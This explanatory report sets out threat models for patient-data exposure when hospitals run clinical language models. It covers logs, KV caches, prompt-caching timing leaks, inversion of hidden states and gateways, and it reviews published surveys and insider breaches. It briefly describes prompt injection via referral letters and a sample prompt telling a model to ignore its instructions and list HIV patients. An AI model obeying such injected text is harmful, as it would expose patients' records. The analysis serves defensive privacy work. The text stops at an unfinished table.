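# Who can see patient data while a clinical language model is running: threat models for internal and external adversaries

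## How a clinical language model serves a request, and where the patient's data can be read

A clinical language model is a large language model that hospital staff use for work on patient records, such as drafting letters or summarising charts. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, and it produces text one fragment at a time, each time predicting what should come next. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. To get a summary of a patient's hospital stay, the hospital has to give the model the notes from that stay, which are full of protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for health information that someone can tie to a person.

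The text of a request passes through networks, servers, temporary stores and log files on its way to the model and back, and different people can observe it at each point. Security researchers describe such situations with a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that adversary can do and already knows. Here the adversary is anyone who might learn patient data they should not, whether deliberately, out of curiosity or by accident. Who that could be depends on the route the data takes.

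Helen Marsh, an invented patient, is 61 and has spent nine days on a medical ward with pneumonia. During the stay, her doctors found that she has HIV. On the morning she goes home, her physician, Daniel Okafor, opens her chart and clicks a button to draft the discharge summary, the letter to the family doctor who takes over her care.

### From the record to the server

Software now assembles the prompt, which is all the text sent to the model in a request, and Dr Okafor types none of it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a real prompt, used in a test of a drafting tool on 292 discharges at the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool came from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software. The prompt contained demographic data, the principal problem, the problem list,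 coded clinical events and clinical notes in chronological order, each with its author, role, service and date. It included laboratory values and imaging results only where a clinician had mentioned them in a note. A similar prompt for Ms Marsh would contain her age and sex, the HIV diagnosis, and whatever else her doctors and nurses wrote down, which may well include her name, her job and her partner.

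The tool puts fixed instructions around the notes. Epic keeps their wording secret, but it used the same template for every patient and specialty in Groningen. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an older Epic tool at UC San Diego Health also used one static prompt. That tool was limited to 8,192 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of input and output combined, and its users chose which notes to include. The Groningen model could take 128,000 tokens, and the tool did not shorten the notes. Each click therefore sends far more of the patient's history than it did with the older tool, along with instructions that an adversary may be able to learn in advance.

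Up to this point, the data is readable text on the hospital's own systems. Before the data leaves, the hospital's computer encrypts it with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), is designed to provide a secure channel between two endpoints, even if an attacker controls the entire network between them. The two computers begin with a handshake, in which they agree on a protocol version and algorithms, the server proves its identity, and both sides derive the same secret keys. They then encrypt the traffic with those keys.

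Someone on that network can't read Ms Marsh's name or diagnosis, but can see which computers are communicating, how large the messages are and when they are sent. The length of an encrypted message follows the length of the text inside it. TLS 1.3 allows padding, extra bytes that disguise a message's true length, but Ford judges in *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future* that the standard so far gives little protection against analysis of lengths and timings.

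TLS protects a request only until it reaches the computer at the other end of the connection, which decrypts the prompt into plain text, as Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK*, their survey of privacy in hospital language models. That computer may belong to a different company from the one that runs the model. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses. Other programs may also handle the readable text. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a filter checks each prompt and answer for harmful content while the request is running.

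### Inside the model server

The server cuts the text into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes and produces one at a time, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) notes that companies publish these lists, partly because they bill by the token. Anyone who has the list can turn the numbers back into Ms Marsh's notes without error, so the numbers are still text for practical purposes.

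The model then processes all the tokens of the prompt together, in a phase called prefill. At each of its many layers, it represents every token by a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In the lowest layers, the numbers for "positive" depend on little more than the word itself. In higher layers they also depend on the preceding text, so "positive" has different numbers after "HIV test" than after "her mood is".

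Attention is the operation that brings in this context. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. The new representation of token t is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens up to and including t:

output(t) = Σ w(t, i) · v(i), over all i ≤ t, with w(t, i) proportional to exp(q(t) · k(i) / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the weights add up to one. A token whose key fits the query well gets a large weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*). Wu and colleagues put its size at roughly one megabyte per token, although the figure varies with the model.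 At that rate, if the template and Ms Marsh's notes come to 10,000 tokens, their cache takes up about ten gigabytes of the server's memory.

Hidden states and the KV cache are not anonymous, even though they are numbers derived from text that nobody can read by eye. In the common designs, each entry belongs to one token at one position, and researchers have reconstructed prompts from such numbers, which is called inversion.

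The server can also keep these numbers after the request ends. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same text have identical cache entries for that text. With prompt caching, the server keeps the KV cache of a finished request and reuses it when a new request begins the same way. OpenAI caches openings of at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models and requires an exact match, so one early change makes everything after it unusable. When Dr Okafor moves on to his next patient, the server can reuse the part that covers the template, provided the template comes first. If he clicks the button for Ms Marsh a second time, the server can reuse her notes as well. Either way, reuse shortens the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. This creates a privacy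 weakness, because a fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent the same opening.

Cache lifetime depends on the provider and the model. Microsoft offers no way to switch off prompt caching for OpenAI's models on Azure. Caches held in memory disappear within an hour of their last use, but models newer than GPT-5.4 support only a policy that keeps entries for up to 24 hours, if necessary on storage attached to the machines. OpenAI also keeps caches on its own service for at most 24 hours, and may store the cached numbers in encrypted form.

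After prefill, the model enters the decoding phase. It generates the letter one token at a time, using each token as input for the next, and every new token adds its own keys and values to the cache. The output is readable text again as soon as it is generated. Many services stream it, sending each piece as the model generates it, so Dr Okafor can watch the letter appear on his screen. With streaming, an observer on the network sees a long series of small encrypted messages, each with its own size and arrival time, instead of one large one.

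### What stays in the logs

Most server software also keeps logs, which are records of its activity that help staff find faults and abuse. Some logs contain only times and token counts, but others contain the whole prompt and answer, so Ms Marsh's diagnosis stays in a readable file long after the letter has gone out.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention, which, if approved, keeps their content out of those logs. When Microsoft's automated system detects signs of misuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses, which authorised employees can then read. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it does not store the customer's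 prompts and responses for abuse monitoring or have employees review them. Mehri and colleagues report that review by outside staff was turned off in Groningen.

When a hospital runs the model on its own server, its administrators decide whether prompts are logged. In recent versions of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, the text of a prompt is logged only if an administrator turns on request logging and sets the level of detail to "debug", according to the forum thread *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*. That is a sensible default, but an administrator is likely to change it when troubleshooting, and the log will then contain real patients' prompts.

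### Three deployments

Where all this happens decides who can see it, and three arrangements cover most of what hospitals do.

In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on the hospital's own server. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland, where three openly available models ran on two graphics processors inside the hospital. Four physicians who tried to tell the best model's notes from human ones were right 51.7% of the time, about what guessing would give, so quality is not an obvious reason to send the data elsewhere. The team also replaced identifying details before the text reached the model, although the input still included admission and discharge dates, the history of the illness and the diagnoses. An outsider has to get into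 the hospital's network to reach any of this, but hospital staff are already on it. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, its access key protects only some of the server's addresses, and many other sensitive ones require no authentication. A hospital that relies on the key alone therefore leaves those addresses open to any computer that can connect to the server.

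Groningen uses the second arrangement, a cloud provider under contract. In the United States such a provider is a business associate, a company that handles PHI on behalf of a hospital or insurer. Microsoft states that neither its other customers nor OpenAI can access the prompts it processes on Azure. Mehri and colleagues go further and write that decrypted inputs and outputs stayed within the hospital's secure infrastructure, out of reach of external parties. This seems to conflict with the rest of their description, because the model ran on Azure, and Microsoft says it hosts these models in its own Azure environment. The two accounts are consistent only if the hospital counts rented computing capacity as its own. A contract can forbid Microsoft's staff to read the data, and technical controls can make that difficult, but a model ordinarily has to process decrypted text. Some providers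 offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator.

The third arrangement adds a gateway, an intermediary service that receives requests and forwards them to a model provider. A hospital or software vendor may want one to reach several models through a single address, or to manage costs and access centrally. The gateway ordinarily decrypts the request, holds it as readable text, and opens a second TLS connection to the provider, so Ms Marsh's notes pass through two organisations, each with its own logs. The arrangement is similar for Claude, Anthropic's model, on Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Microsoft runs the interface and the billing, while Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages.

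The intermediary can also run inside the hospital. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a small computer on the hospital network collects the records of newborns in intensive care, builds the prompts and handles failed requests, and only the generation step goes to OpenAI. The database stays in the hospital, but OpenAI still receives everything in the prompt.

A gateway can also weaken the separation between customers. Microsoft does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions, but a gateway may send all its clients' requests through a single subscription, so this rule does not keep their caches separate. OpenAI advises companies that serve several customers through one account to give each customer its own cache key.

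| What someone can observe | Hospital's own server | Provider under contract | Provider through a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompt and answer | Hospital | Hospital and provider | Hospital, gateway operator and provider |
| Hidden states and KV cache | Hospital's administrators | Provider | Provider |
| Only size and timing of messages | Anyone on the hospital network | Anyone on the route to the provider | Anyone on either part of the route |
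| Own requests on the same server | Other hospital staff | Other customers | Other customers, including the gateway's other clients |

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model starts with what needs protecting. For Ms Marsh, that is her diagnosis, its link to her name, and perhaps the fact that she was in hospital at all. In *Encrypting record headers*, a post to the mailing list of the engineers who design TLS, Peter complained that starting with a defence and counting whatever it stops as a threat "is not a threat model". He wanted the threats written down before anyone discussed countermeasures.

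The adversary comes next. Wu and colleagues, whose adversary is another user of the same model server, set out a goal (to reconstruct other people's prompts), capabilities (those of an ordinary user, with no control over the server) and knowledge (the server's default inner workings and the published token list). Change any of these and the attack may fail, or become trivial. Five fields are enough to describe everyone who might see Ms Marsh's data and to compare them with one another:

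- Position: where the adversary stands, for instance on the ward, in the IT department, on the network or at the provider.
- Access: what reaches them, whether readable text, numbers derived from text, or only size and timing.
- Prior knowledge: what they know beforehand, such as the wording of the template or the date on which Ms Marsh went home.
- What they learn: anything from the whole letter to a single fact about her.
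- Kind of evidence: an incident, an experiment or an argument.

Someone who guesses that a patient on a medical ward is over 60 will often be right even if no data has leaked. Fu and colleagues, who study what can be inferred about users from a model's internal state, therefore count a disclosure only when the adversary's predictions about people outside the training data beat a baseline that uses only the training labels.

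The kinds of evidence have different strengths. An incident proves that data got out of a working system but rarely shows how often this happens. An experiment gives success rates, but under conditions the researchers chose. Fu and colleagues, for example, measured attacks only on their own workloads. The claim that whoever runs the server can read the prompt is an argument from how the system works, and a strong one, because the server has to decrypt the request.

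An internal adversary has legitimate access to the hospital or its systems, such as a clinician, analyst or administrator. An external adversary, such as a network observer, another customer of the same service or an intruder, has no such access. The contracted provider doesn't fit neatly into either category. Tahera and colleagues place semi-trusted cloud platforms among the external adversaries, but the provider's engineers are authorized to access the machines that process the prompt. For these engineers, the position field is more informative than the internal or external label.

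Adversaries in the same position can behave differently. An honest-but-curious party runs the system as promised but reads whatever it can see, as when an engineer at the provider browses the logs out of interest. A malicious party also interferes, for example by sending crafted requests, installing a program that copies prompts, or using a colleague's password. The two behaviours call for different defences. A rule against changing the software does not stop a curious engineer who only reads, while keeping prompts out of the logs prevents both the engineer and the password thief from reading them there.

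The accidental reader has no bad intentions. Suppose the drafting tool fails one night and an administrator at Ms Marsh's hospital turns on debug logging to find out why. The log shows her letter, and the administrator, who lives on her street, learns that she has HIV. In the five fields, this is an internal adversary with access to readable text, who needed no prior knowledge beyond recognising a name and who learned everything. The evidence is an argument, since the case is invented. Ms Marsh has lost as much privacy as if the administrator had gone looking for her letter. Such readers are also hard to catch, because internal exposure happens during legitimate work and rarely sets off an alarm, as Tahera and colleagues observe.

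## A published threat model for hospital language models, and other ways of drawing one

An administrator who reads a patient's letter while repairing the drafting tool also belongs to the first group of adversaries that Tahera and colleagues list for hospitals. Their survey has separate threat models for data preparation, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, here on hospital data) and inference. Only the last applies to requests like Dr Okafor's.

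### Adversaries, abilities and leak points

Tahera and colleagues name three groups of internal adversaries. IT operators and platform engineers look for faults in monitoring dashboards, logs and GPU memory, where the KV cache may hold an entire conversation. Clinicians and data scientists paste long excerpts of records into prompts to test a model, and the text then turns up in logs and error reports. Teams that run specialised tools, for example to extract findings from pathology reports, may store or inspect hidden states while tuning those tools.

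They call insiders the most persistent risk because insiders work with the running system every day. This reasoning is about opportunity, and we would need breach statistics to know whether insiders also cause most of the harm.

There are four kinds of outsider. People who can query the model may probe its answers to find out whether its developers adapted it on data from a small group of patients, such as people with a rare cancer at one hospital. Cloud platforms that the hospital only partly trusts may reconstruct text from hidden states or answers. Network observers may infer from the size and timing of encrypted messages how much PHI a prompt contains. Finally, in split inference, where the hospital runs some of the model's layers and a cloud service runs the rest, adversaries may intercept the hidden states that travel between the two.

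Tahera and colleagues also grade adversaries by what they know and can do. The lowest level is clinicians, analysts and IT operators, who know what the prompts look like, can open logs, and mostly leak data by accident. The middle level is engineers and cloud operators, who know where the system keeps memory dumps, hidden states and logs, and can copy them unnoticed. The top level is adversaries such as state-linked groups, who hold other clinical datasets and compare them with the model's output to pick out rare conditions. The scale mostly measures technical means, so the administrator on Ms Marsh's street ranks low, although knowing her personally may be more useful than any dataset.

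The threat model then lists six points at which data can leak and six types of attack, which match up roughly as follows.

| Leak point | How patient data gets out | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and hidden states | The server holds the prompt as plain text and computes numbers that someone can turn back into text | Prompt reconstruction, embedding inversion |
| KV cache | A copy of the server's memory contains the conversation | Prompt reconstruction |
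| Returned text | The answer repeats an earlier prompt, or is specific enough to point to a patient | Output-based inference |
| Split inference | Hidden states cross the network between hospital and cloud | Interception of hidden states |
| Restoration vectors | Numbers that stand in for deleted phrases reveal those phrases | Recovery of the deleted details |
| Logs | Traces keep prompts, answers and hidden states | Linking one patient's sessions over time |

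Restoration vectors come from a privacy defence. The hospital's software deletes sensitive phrases, such as a positive HIV test, from the notes before sending them to the server. It also sends a restoration vector, a list of numbers with random noise added, which helps the server make up for the missing phrases. With too little noise, the vector reveals what was deleted.

Restoration vectors and split inference can leak patient data only in systems that use them. Neither Mehri and colleagues in Groningen nor Burn and colleagues in Aarau describe such a system. If Ms Marsh's hospital sends ordinary text to an ordinary service, it can rule out both risks.

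A summary table lists these threats with defences, the limits of those defences, and recommendations. Tahera and colleagues review six families of defence, including noise in the prompt, computation on encrypted data and protection of the KV cache, but none is designed for logs. They mention logs only in the limits, where they warn that debugging tools often keep raw prompts after a session ends, and in the recommendations, where they advise hospitals to record less and anonymise what they keep. That advice may be the most useful in the table for Ms Marsh's hospital, because much of it requires only a change of settings.

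### Misplaced and missing adversaries

The cloud operator is an outsider in the list of adversaries but is grouped with the engineers in the capability levels. The difference affects the choice of defence. Against an outsider who has only numbers, a hospital might add noise to them. An operator who can open the logs doesn't need to reconstruct anything, so the hospital has to rely on contracts, short retention or a TEE. The operator of any service that accepts ordinary text is in this second position.

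Sorting adversaries by location also requires knowing where the model runs. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that used patient data with language models. In 188 of them the researchers did not report where the model ran, and in another 57 the reviewers could not tell, which together is more than half. Yet 341 of the 464 studies used ChatGPT, which ran on company servers. At least 122 of the studies with an unknown location must therefore have used ChatGPT, and their prompts very probably went to an outside company. These were research projects, so the figures are weak evidence about tools in daily use, but readers of these studies often could not tell who operated the model.

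The inference threat model leaves out an adversary who is another customer on the same model server. It includes the KV cache among its six leak points, but the adversary there is someone who obtains a copy of the server's memory. Another customer, the adversary in the study by Wu and colleagues, needs no such copy. In its section on the privacy risks of shared KV caches, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, counts five publications that independently found that the KV cache leaks the content it stores. Tahera and colleagues mention KV-cache probing once, in a later section on how risks carry over between phases, and treat it mainly as a way to get at patterns the model learned in training.

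The same later section contains the paper's only mention of prompt injection, in which someone writes text that the model mistakes for instructions. Its absence from the inference part is odd, because the attack happens during inference. In a hospital, the text could sit in a referral letter or an imported note written by someone who never uses the model. The six types of attack mostly involve reading or inferring data, so the list barely covers an adversary who changes what the model does.

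### What the citations support

Tahera and colleagues cite a source for most claims, but many of those sources propose defences. For the claim that timing and message sizes reveal PHI, they cite *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for a user and a model provider to compute an answer together without the provider seeing the prompt or the user seeing the model. *PermLLM* reports that a model with six billion parameters produced one token about every three seconds over a simulated connection between two nearby cities. The tests used prompts of 6 to 62 tokens and did not examine what an eavesdropper could learn. The claim is plausible because TLS leaves message size and timing visible, but *PermLLM* provides no evidence for it.

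The evidence for KV-cache leakage is a little better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, consider a malicious program on a phone that reads what the model leaves in the graphics chip's shared memory. The cache reveals the conversation because the same model can continue from it as if it had read the text. The researchers report in one sentence that they repeated an earlier attack of this kind on a Xiaomi phone, but give no figures for how much text they recovered. The result may not carry over to a hospital server, which has different hardware and different programs running alongside the model.

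Yang and colleagues' defence, KV-Shield, scrambles the order of the cached numbers and keeps the key to the scrambling in a TEE. Undoing the scrambling took up to 4.3 seconds for a single layer, and a model has dozens of layers, so they judged the delay too long for generating text in real time. The survey by Tahera and colleagues, however, says that cache protections of this kind have minimal impact on speed, so a hospital that relied on it would expect the defence to be usable.

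The other source for cache leakage, *Transforming the Hybrid Cloud for Emerging AI Workloads* (Chen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024), is a white paper by IBM and the University of Illinois. It sets research goals for the next five to ten years, such as computing that uses far less energy, so it is weak evidence of what leaks today.

For split inference, the threat-model paper cites *PFID* (2024), by a different group, Yang, Li and colleagues. *PFID* divides a model between the user's device and a server, compresses the hidden states that pass between them, and tests the system on machine translation. The threat-model paper also cites two defences against inversion by the cloud platform. One of them, *InferDPT* (2023), alters the words of a prompt before it leaves the user, then uses a second program to extract a coherent answer from the result.

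The second defence, *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023), does include a test of the attack. The user runs part of the model, adds noise to the hidden states and sends them to an untrusted provider. The noise cut the average success rate of inversion by up to 88 percentage points. For a drop that large, the rate without noise must have been at least 88%, which is evidence that unprotected hidden states reveal the text. The tests used BERT, a much smaller and older type of model than those that draft discharge letters.

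Other papers provide direct evidence on large models. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) studies how a user's input can be reconstructed from the KV cache. According to its threat model, services usually encrypt the connection to the user but process and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of numbers would slow the answer too much. However, OpenAI says it may store cached numbers in encrypted form. *LLMs in Cloud* also reports that researchers recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3 with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of original tokens recovered. Tahera and colleagues cite neither result.

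Some of their claims, such as that logs can expose prompts, hardly need an experiment. They do cite studies of attacks by people who query the model, but the attack they describe, working out whose data was used for fine-tuning, would not reveal the notes in Dr Okafor's request.

Their search method may explain the pattern. For privacy and security, they searched databases for the word "privacy" and for protective techniques such as differential privacy, federated learning and access control. None of the terms they list names an attack or a side channel. They also set out to include only work on healthcare data or clinical workflows. That rule would exclude most research on co-tenants, although they did include PermLLM and KV-Shield, which have no connection with hospitals either. The resulting list is useful for finding places where data might leak, but it is a poor guide to how likely each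 leak is.

### Starting from a diagram of the system

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi begin with the system and ask what could go wrong in each part. Their example is a health assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, adapted from the open-source project openCHA. They assume the hospital downloads a finished model and runs it on its own infrastructure.

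The threat model starts with a data flow diagram of five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and the 33 flows of data between them. It then adds eight trust boundaries, which are lines around groups of components that trust one another. The analysis generally leaves out components inside a boundary and closely examines every flow that crosses one.

Finally, they check the elements against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat:

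- Spoofing: pretending to be someone else.
- Tampering: changing data or software.
- Repudiation: being able to deny an action because nobody can prove it.
- Information disclosure: letting data reach people who should not have it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have.

The kind of element in the diagram determines which of the six threats the analyst checks for. Outside parties are checked for spoofing and repudiation, data flows for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six. The way the analyst draws the diagram therefore affects which threats are considered. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the language model as a process because it acts on what it receives. They had also considered drawing it as a data store, which would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege.

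The threat model takes its threats from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, two entries from a list by the security organisation OWASP, and conventional attacks such as eavesdropping. For lack of space, the paper includes the analysis of only one element of each kind.

The method exposes risks that a list of adversaries can miss. Prompt injection appears twice, in the flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that a hospital can both filter incoming prompts and train the model to refuse injected ones, two jobs that usually belong to separate teams. The diagram also includes a translation service outside the hospital. When a patient writes in another language, the software sends the question to that service, so a company unconnected to the language model may receive health information.

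People inside the hospital are harder to find in the threat model. Its five outside parties are the user, the translation service, a knowledge base, a set of analysis models and the site that supplies the language model. No element represents an IT administrator. The monitoring process and the store of logs are inside the same trust boundary, so the method treats the flow between them as trusted, though an administrator might find Ms Marsh's letter there. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention employees who misuse their access, but under repudiation by the user.

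They also say that they have not done a full privacy analysis, which would need a framework such as LINDDUN. LINDDUN applies the same kind of step-by-step check to privacy, including whether someone can link two records, identify the person behind them or detect that a record exists. For Ms Marsh, those questions matter as much as disclosure of the text. An observer who links a request to her discharge date learns that she was in hospital, even without reading her notes.

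### Sorting by component or by phase

Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, sort attacks by which of the four components of Google's Secure AI Framework they target: data, model, application or infrastructure. The data component covers poisoned training data and leaks during joint training by several hospitals. The model component covers attacks that recover training data. Most threats to Dr Okafor's request fall under the application component, which includes leaks between sessions and leaks from systems that retrieve documents for the model. The infrastructure component covers tampered models from public repositories.

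This arrangement shows a hospital which part of the system to repair. It also covers a leak that the other classifications barely address. Aroua and colleagues point out that a clinical system has to separate data by patient, episode of care, staff role and institution, as well as by login session. If the drafting tool carried Ms Marsh's notes into the letter for Dr Okafor's next patient, a family doctor would receive the wrong woman's diagnosis even though there was no adversary in the usual sense.

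The evidence is thinner. Aroua and colleagues warn that copies of memory containing KV caches may expose telemedicine transcripts and oncology notes, the same examples that Tahera and colleagues use, but they cite no experiment. Aroua and colleagues also cite Tahera and colleagues on the reconstruction of notes from hidden states, and the sources given there are largely defence papers. The two surveys rely on much of the same evidence, so they don't independently confirm each other.

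*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Viewpoint article in a medical informatics journal, sorts threats by when they arise. Before deployment, someone may corrupt the training data or the model itself. After deployment, the threats are prompt injection and adversarial inputs (prompts with small changes that cause the model to give wrong or unsafe answers). In one example, a user tells the model to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. That could expose Ms Marsh if the model can search the hospital's records. A tool that receives one patient's notes at a time, like the one in Groningen, could not produce such a list.

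Goh and colleagues are the most practical of the four groups because their checklist assigns each safeguard to developers, hospital IT security, clinical governance committees or clinicians. Hospital IT security has to keep and review audit logs, but the threat model of Tahera and colleagues lists IT staff with access to logs as its first adversaries. Both are reasonable, so a hospital that follows the checklist should also decide who checks the people reading the logs and whether the logs need to contain prompts at all.

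### One cloud engineer under four classifications

Suppose Ms Marsh's hospital contracts with a cloud provider to run its language model. The model server crashes, and an engineer at the provider opens a copy of its memory to find the cause. The copy contains Ms Marsh's notes, partly as text and partly as KV cache. The engineer has permission to open it and only wants to fix the server.

| Who classifies | Sorted by | Where the engineer falls | What the classification hides |
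|---|---|---|---|
| Tahera and colleagues | Location and capability | An outsider in one list, a mid-level actor beside engineers in the other | Whether she has to reconstruct the notes or can simply read them |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Element of the system | Nowhere if the hospital runs the model, part of an outside party if it uses a provider's interface | Her reading of the notes |
| Aroua and colleagues | Component | Under application for the memory copy, under infrastructure for the provider's lack of transparency | That one person is involved in both |
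| Goh and colleagues | Phase | After deployment, but under none of the listed threats | Anyone who sees data without attacking the model |

Nagaraja and Bahsi consider what would change if the hospital used a provider's interface. The model would become an outside party in the diagram, and the main threats would be that someone impersonates it or that nobody can prove what it did. Under the rules of their method, information disclosure does not apply to outside parties. The method would still check the connection to the provider for eavesdroppers, but it would miss a provider's employee who reads the data after it arrives. They leave some other risks at outside suppliers to service agreements. A hospital could do the same here, but it would need to know what its agreement says about memory copies.

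Aroua and colleagues offer the most help with the engineer, although their scheme treats her case in two parts. They say a TEE can shield PHI from cloud administrators, and they recommend contracts that limit how long a provider keeps data and how else it may use it. They also warn that a hospital has trouble checking whether a provider follows these rules when it cannot see the provider's systems. The checklist by Goh and colleagues makes hospital IT security responsible for monitoring access and keeping audit logs, but no item covers the provider's own staff, so it assigns nobody to find out who opened the memory copy.

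## Hospital staff and administrators

On 23 September 2024, doctors at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, met by video for hepatology rounds to discuss patients with liver disease. An AI transcription tool called Otter.ai joined the call without notice, recorded it, and emailed the participants a summary and access to the full transcript. This account comes from *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, dated 27 October 2025. Most of the facts rest on the hospital's own report.

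### A former doctor's transcription tool

The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left. *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* (Scassa) points out that the hospital deactivated his work email account, but this did not stop invitations to his personal address. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, where the tool found the link to the meeting.

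The transcript covered seven inpatients and included their names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment. The email was addressed to 65 people. When the hospital told them to delete it, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The regulator gives no dates for their departures, so some may already have left when the email was sent.

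Most of the recipients were probably doctors who could have heard the discussion anyway. The more serious exposure was to people who had left the hospital and to Otter.ai, whose product the hospital had never approved. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that it had been deleted.

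The hospital informed the regulator on 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting, and wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died. It sent one letter to an estate trustee. It knew of no trustee for the other patient, so it placed that letter in the patient's record.

The regulator recommended changes but did not order any or impose a fine. It wanted the hospital to contact Otter.ai directly to request deletion, remove the email from the 12 remaining hospital accounts, and check whether departing staff lose all their access, including calendar invitations. It also recommended a virtual lobby for meetings about patients, where the host has to admit each participant, which would probably have stopped the tool. The hospital's firewall already blocked Otter.ai, but only for people on site, and this tool joined through a former employee's account.

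The case fits awkwardly into the division between internal and external adversaries. The physician was an outsider, but an insider had invited him, and there is no sign that he meant to spy on anyone.

### Where staff come across prompts

Otter.ai was never part of the hospital's own systems, but staff who maintain an approved drafting tool can also come across patients' notes during their normal work, most obviously in debugging logs.

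Engineers also use traces, which follow a single request through every program that handles it. To help locate faults, a trace may store each program's input and output. If three programs handle Dr Okafor's request, one trace could contain Ms Marsh's notes three times. Dashboards chart speed and errors from these records, and many let the viewer click on a failed request to see its details. An engineer who only wants to know why the tool was slow may therefore end up reading a patient's history.

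Failed requests can also leave traces of patient data. In their threat model for data preparation, Tahera and colleagues list temporary exports and the output of failed jobs among the places that insiders know how to find. The software that collects notes for a prompt may leave similar files if it crashes partway through. If the model server crashes, an administrator may save a memory snapshot, which can contain readable notes.

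Testers may be tempted to use real patient records because they make tests realistic, but prompts containing those records may also reach the testers' colleagues through error reports and monitoring systems. A patient's treatment does not require any of those colleagues to read her notes.

### Unapproved tools

Staff can also enter patient data into a model that the hospital doesn't control. If Dr Okafor pastes the approved letter into his personal chatbot account to shorten it, Ms Marsh's diagnosis goes to a company that has no agreement with the hospital and may keep it in its logs.

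Several American institutions reported such cases in the autumn of 2026. Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Two mental health facilities run by Washington State had smaller cases, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based partly on the trade publication *The HIPAA Journal*. At one, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and medication. The state notified the families of 12 patients there, and the incidents affected 4 more patients at the second facility. The facilities told the employees to delete the uploaded content before closing their accounts.

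Staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology data into AI tools between 10 and 20 June 2026, and the institution first learned of this on 6 September (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The data contained no patient names but included medical record numbers, examination dates and clinical information. Record numbers mean little to outsiders, but a colleague with access to the record system can use one to find the patient's name in seconds.

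These cases are known only because somebody noticed them, so they are a poor guide to the total number. 葉 cites a survey by *The HIPAA Journal* in which 40% of hospital employees had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted doing so themselves. The second figure is probably too low, since people tend to underreport breaking rules. Neither figure shows how many of these uses involved patient data.

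Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a similar pattern across all industries. It reported that 67% of users reached AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts. The share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices, with or without permission, rose from 15% to 45% in a year. However, employees most often sent source code to outside AI services, so the report is better evidence that they use these services at work than that patient records are lost this way.

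### Incidents, patients and motives

Tahera and colleagues call internal adversaries the most persistent risk. To test this against breach statistics, it helps to separate the number of incidents from the number of patients affected. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) collects breach reports from hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, and treats breaches affecting 500 or more people separately from smaller ones. Its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives these figures for 2024.

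| Type of breach | Size of breach | Reports | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
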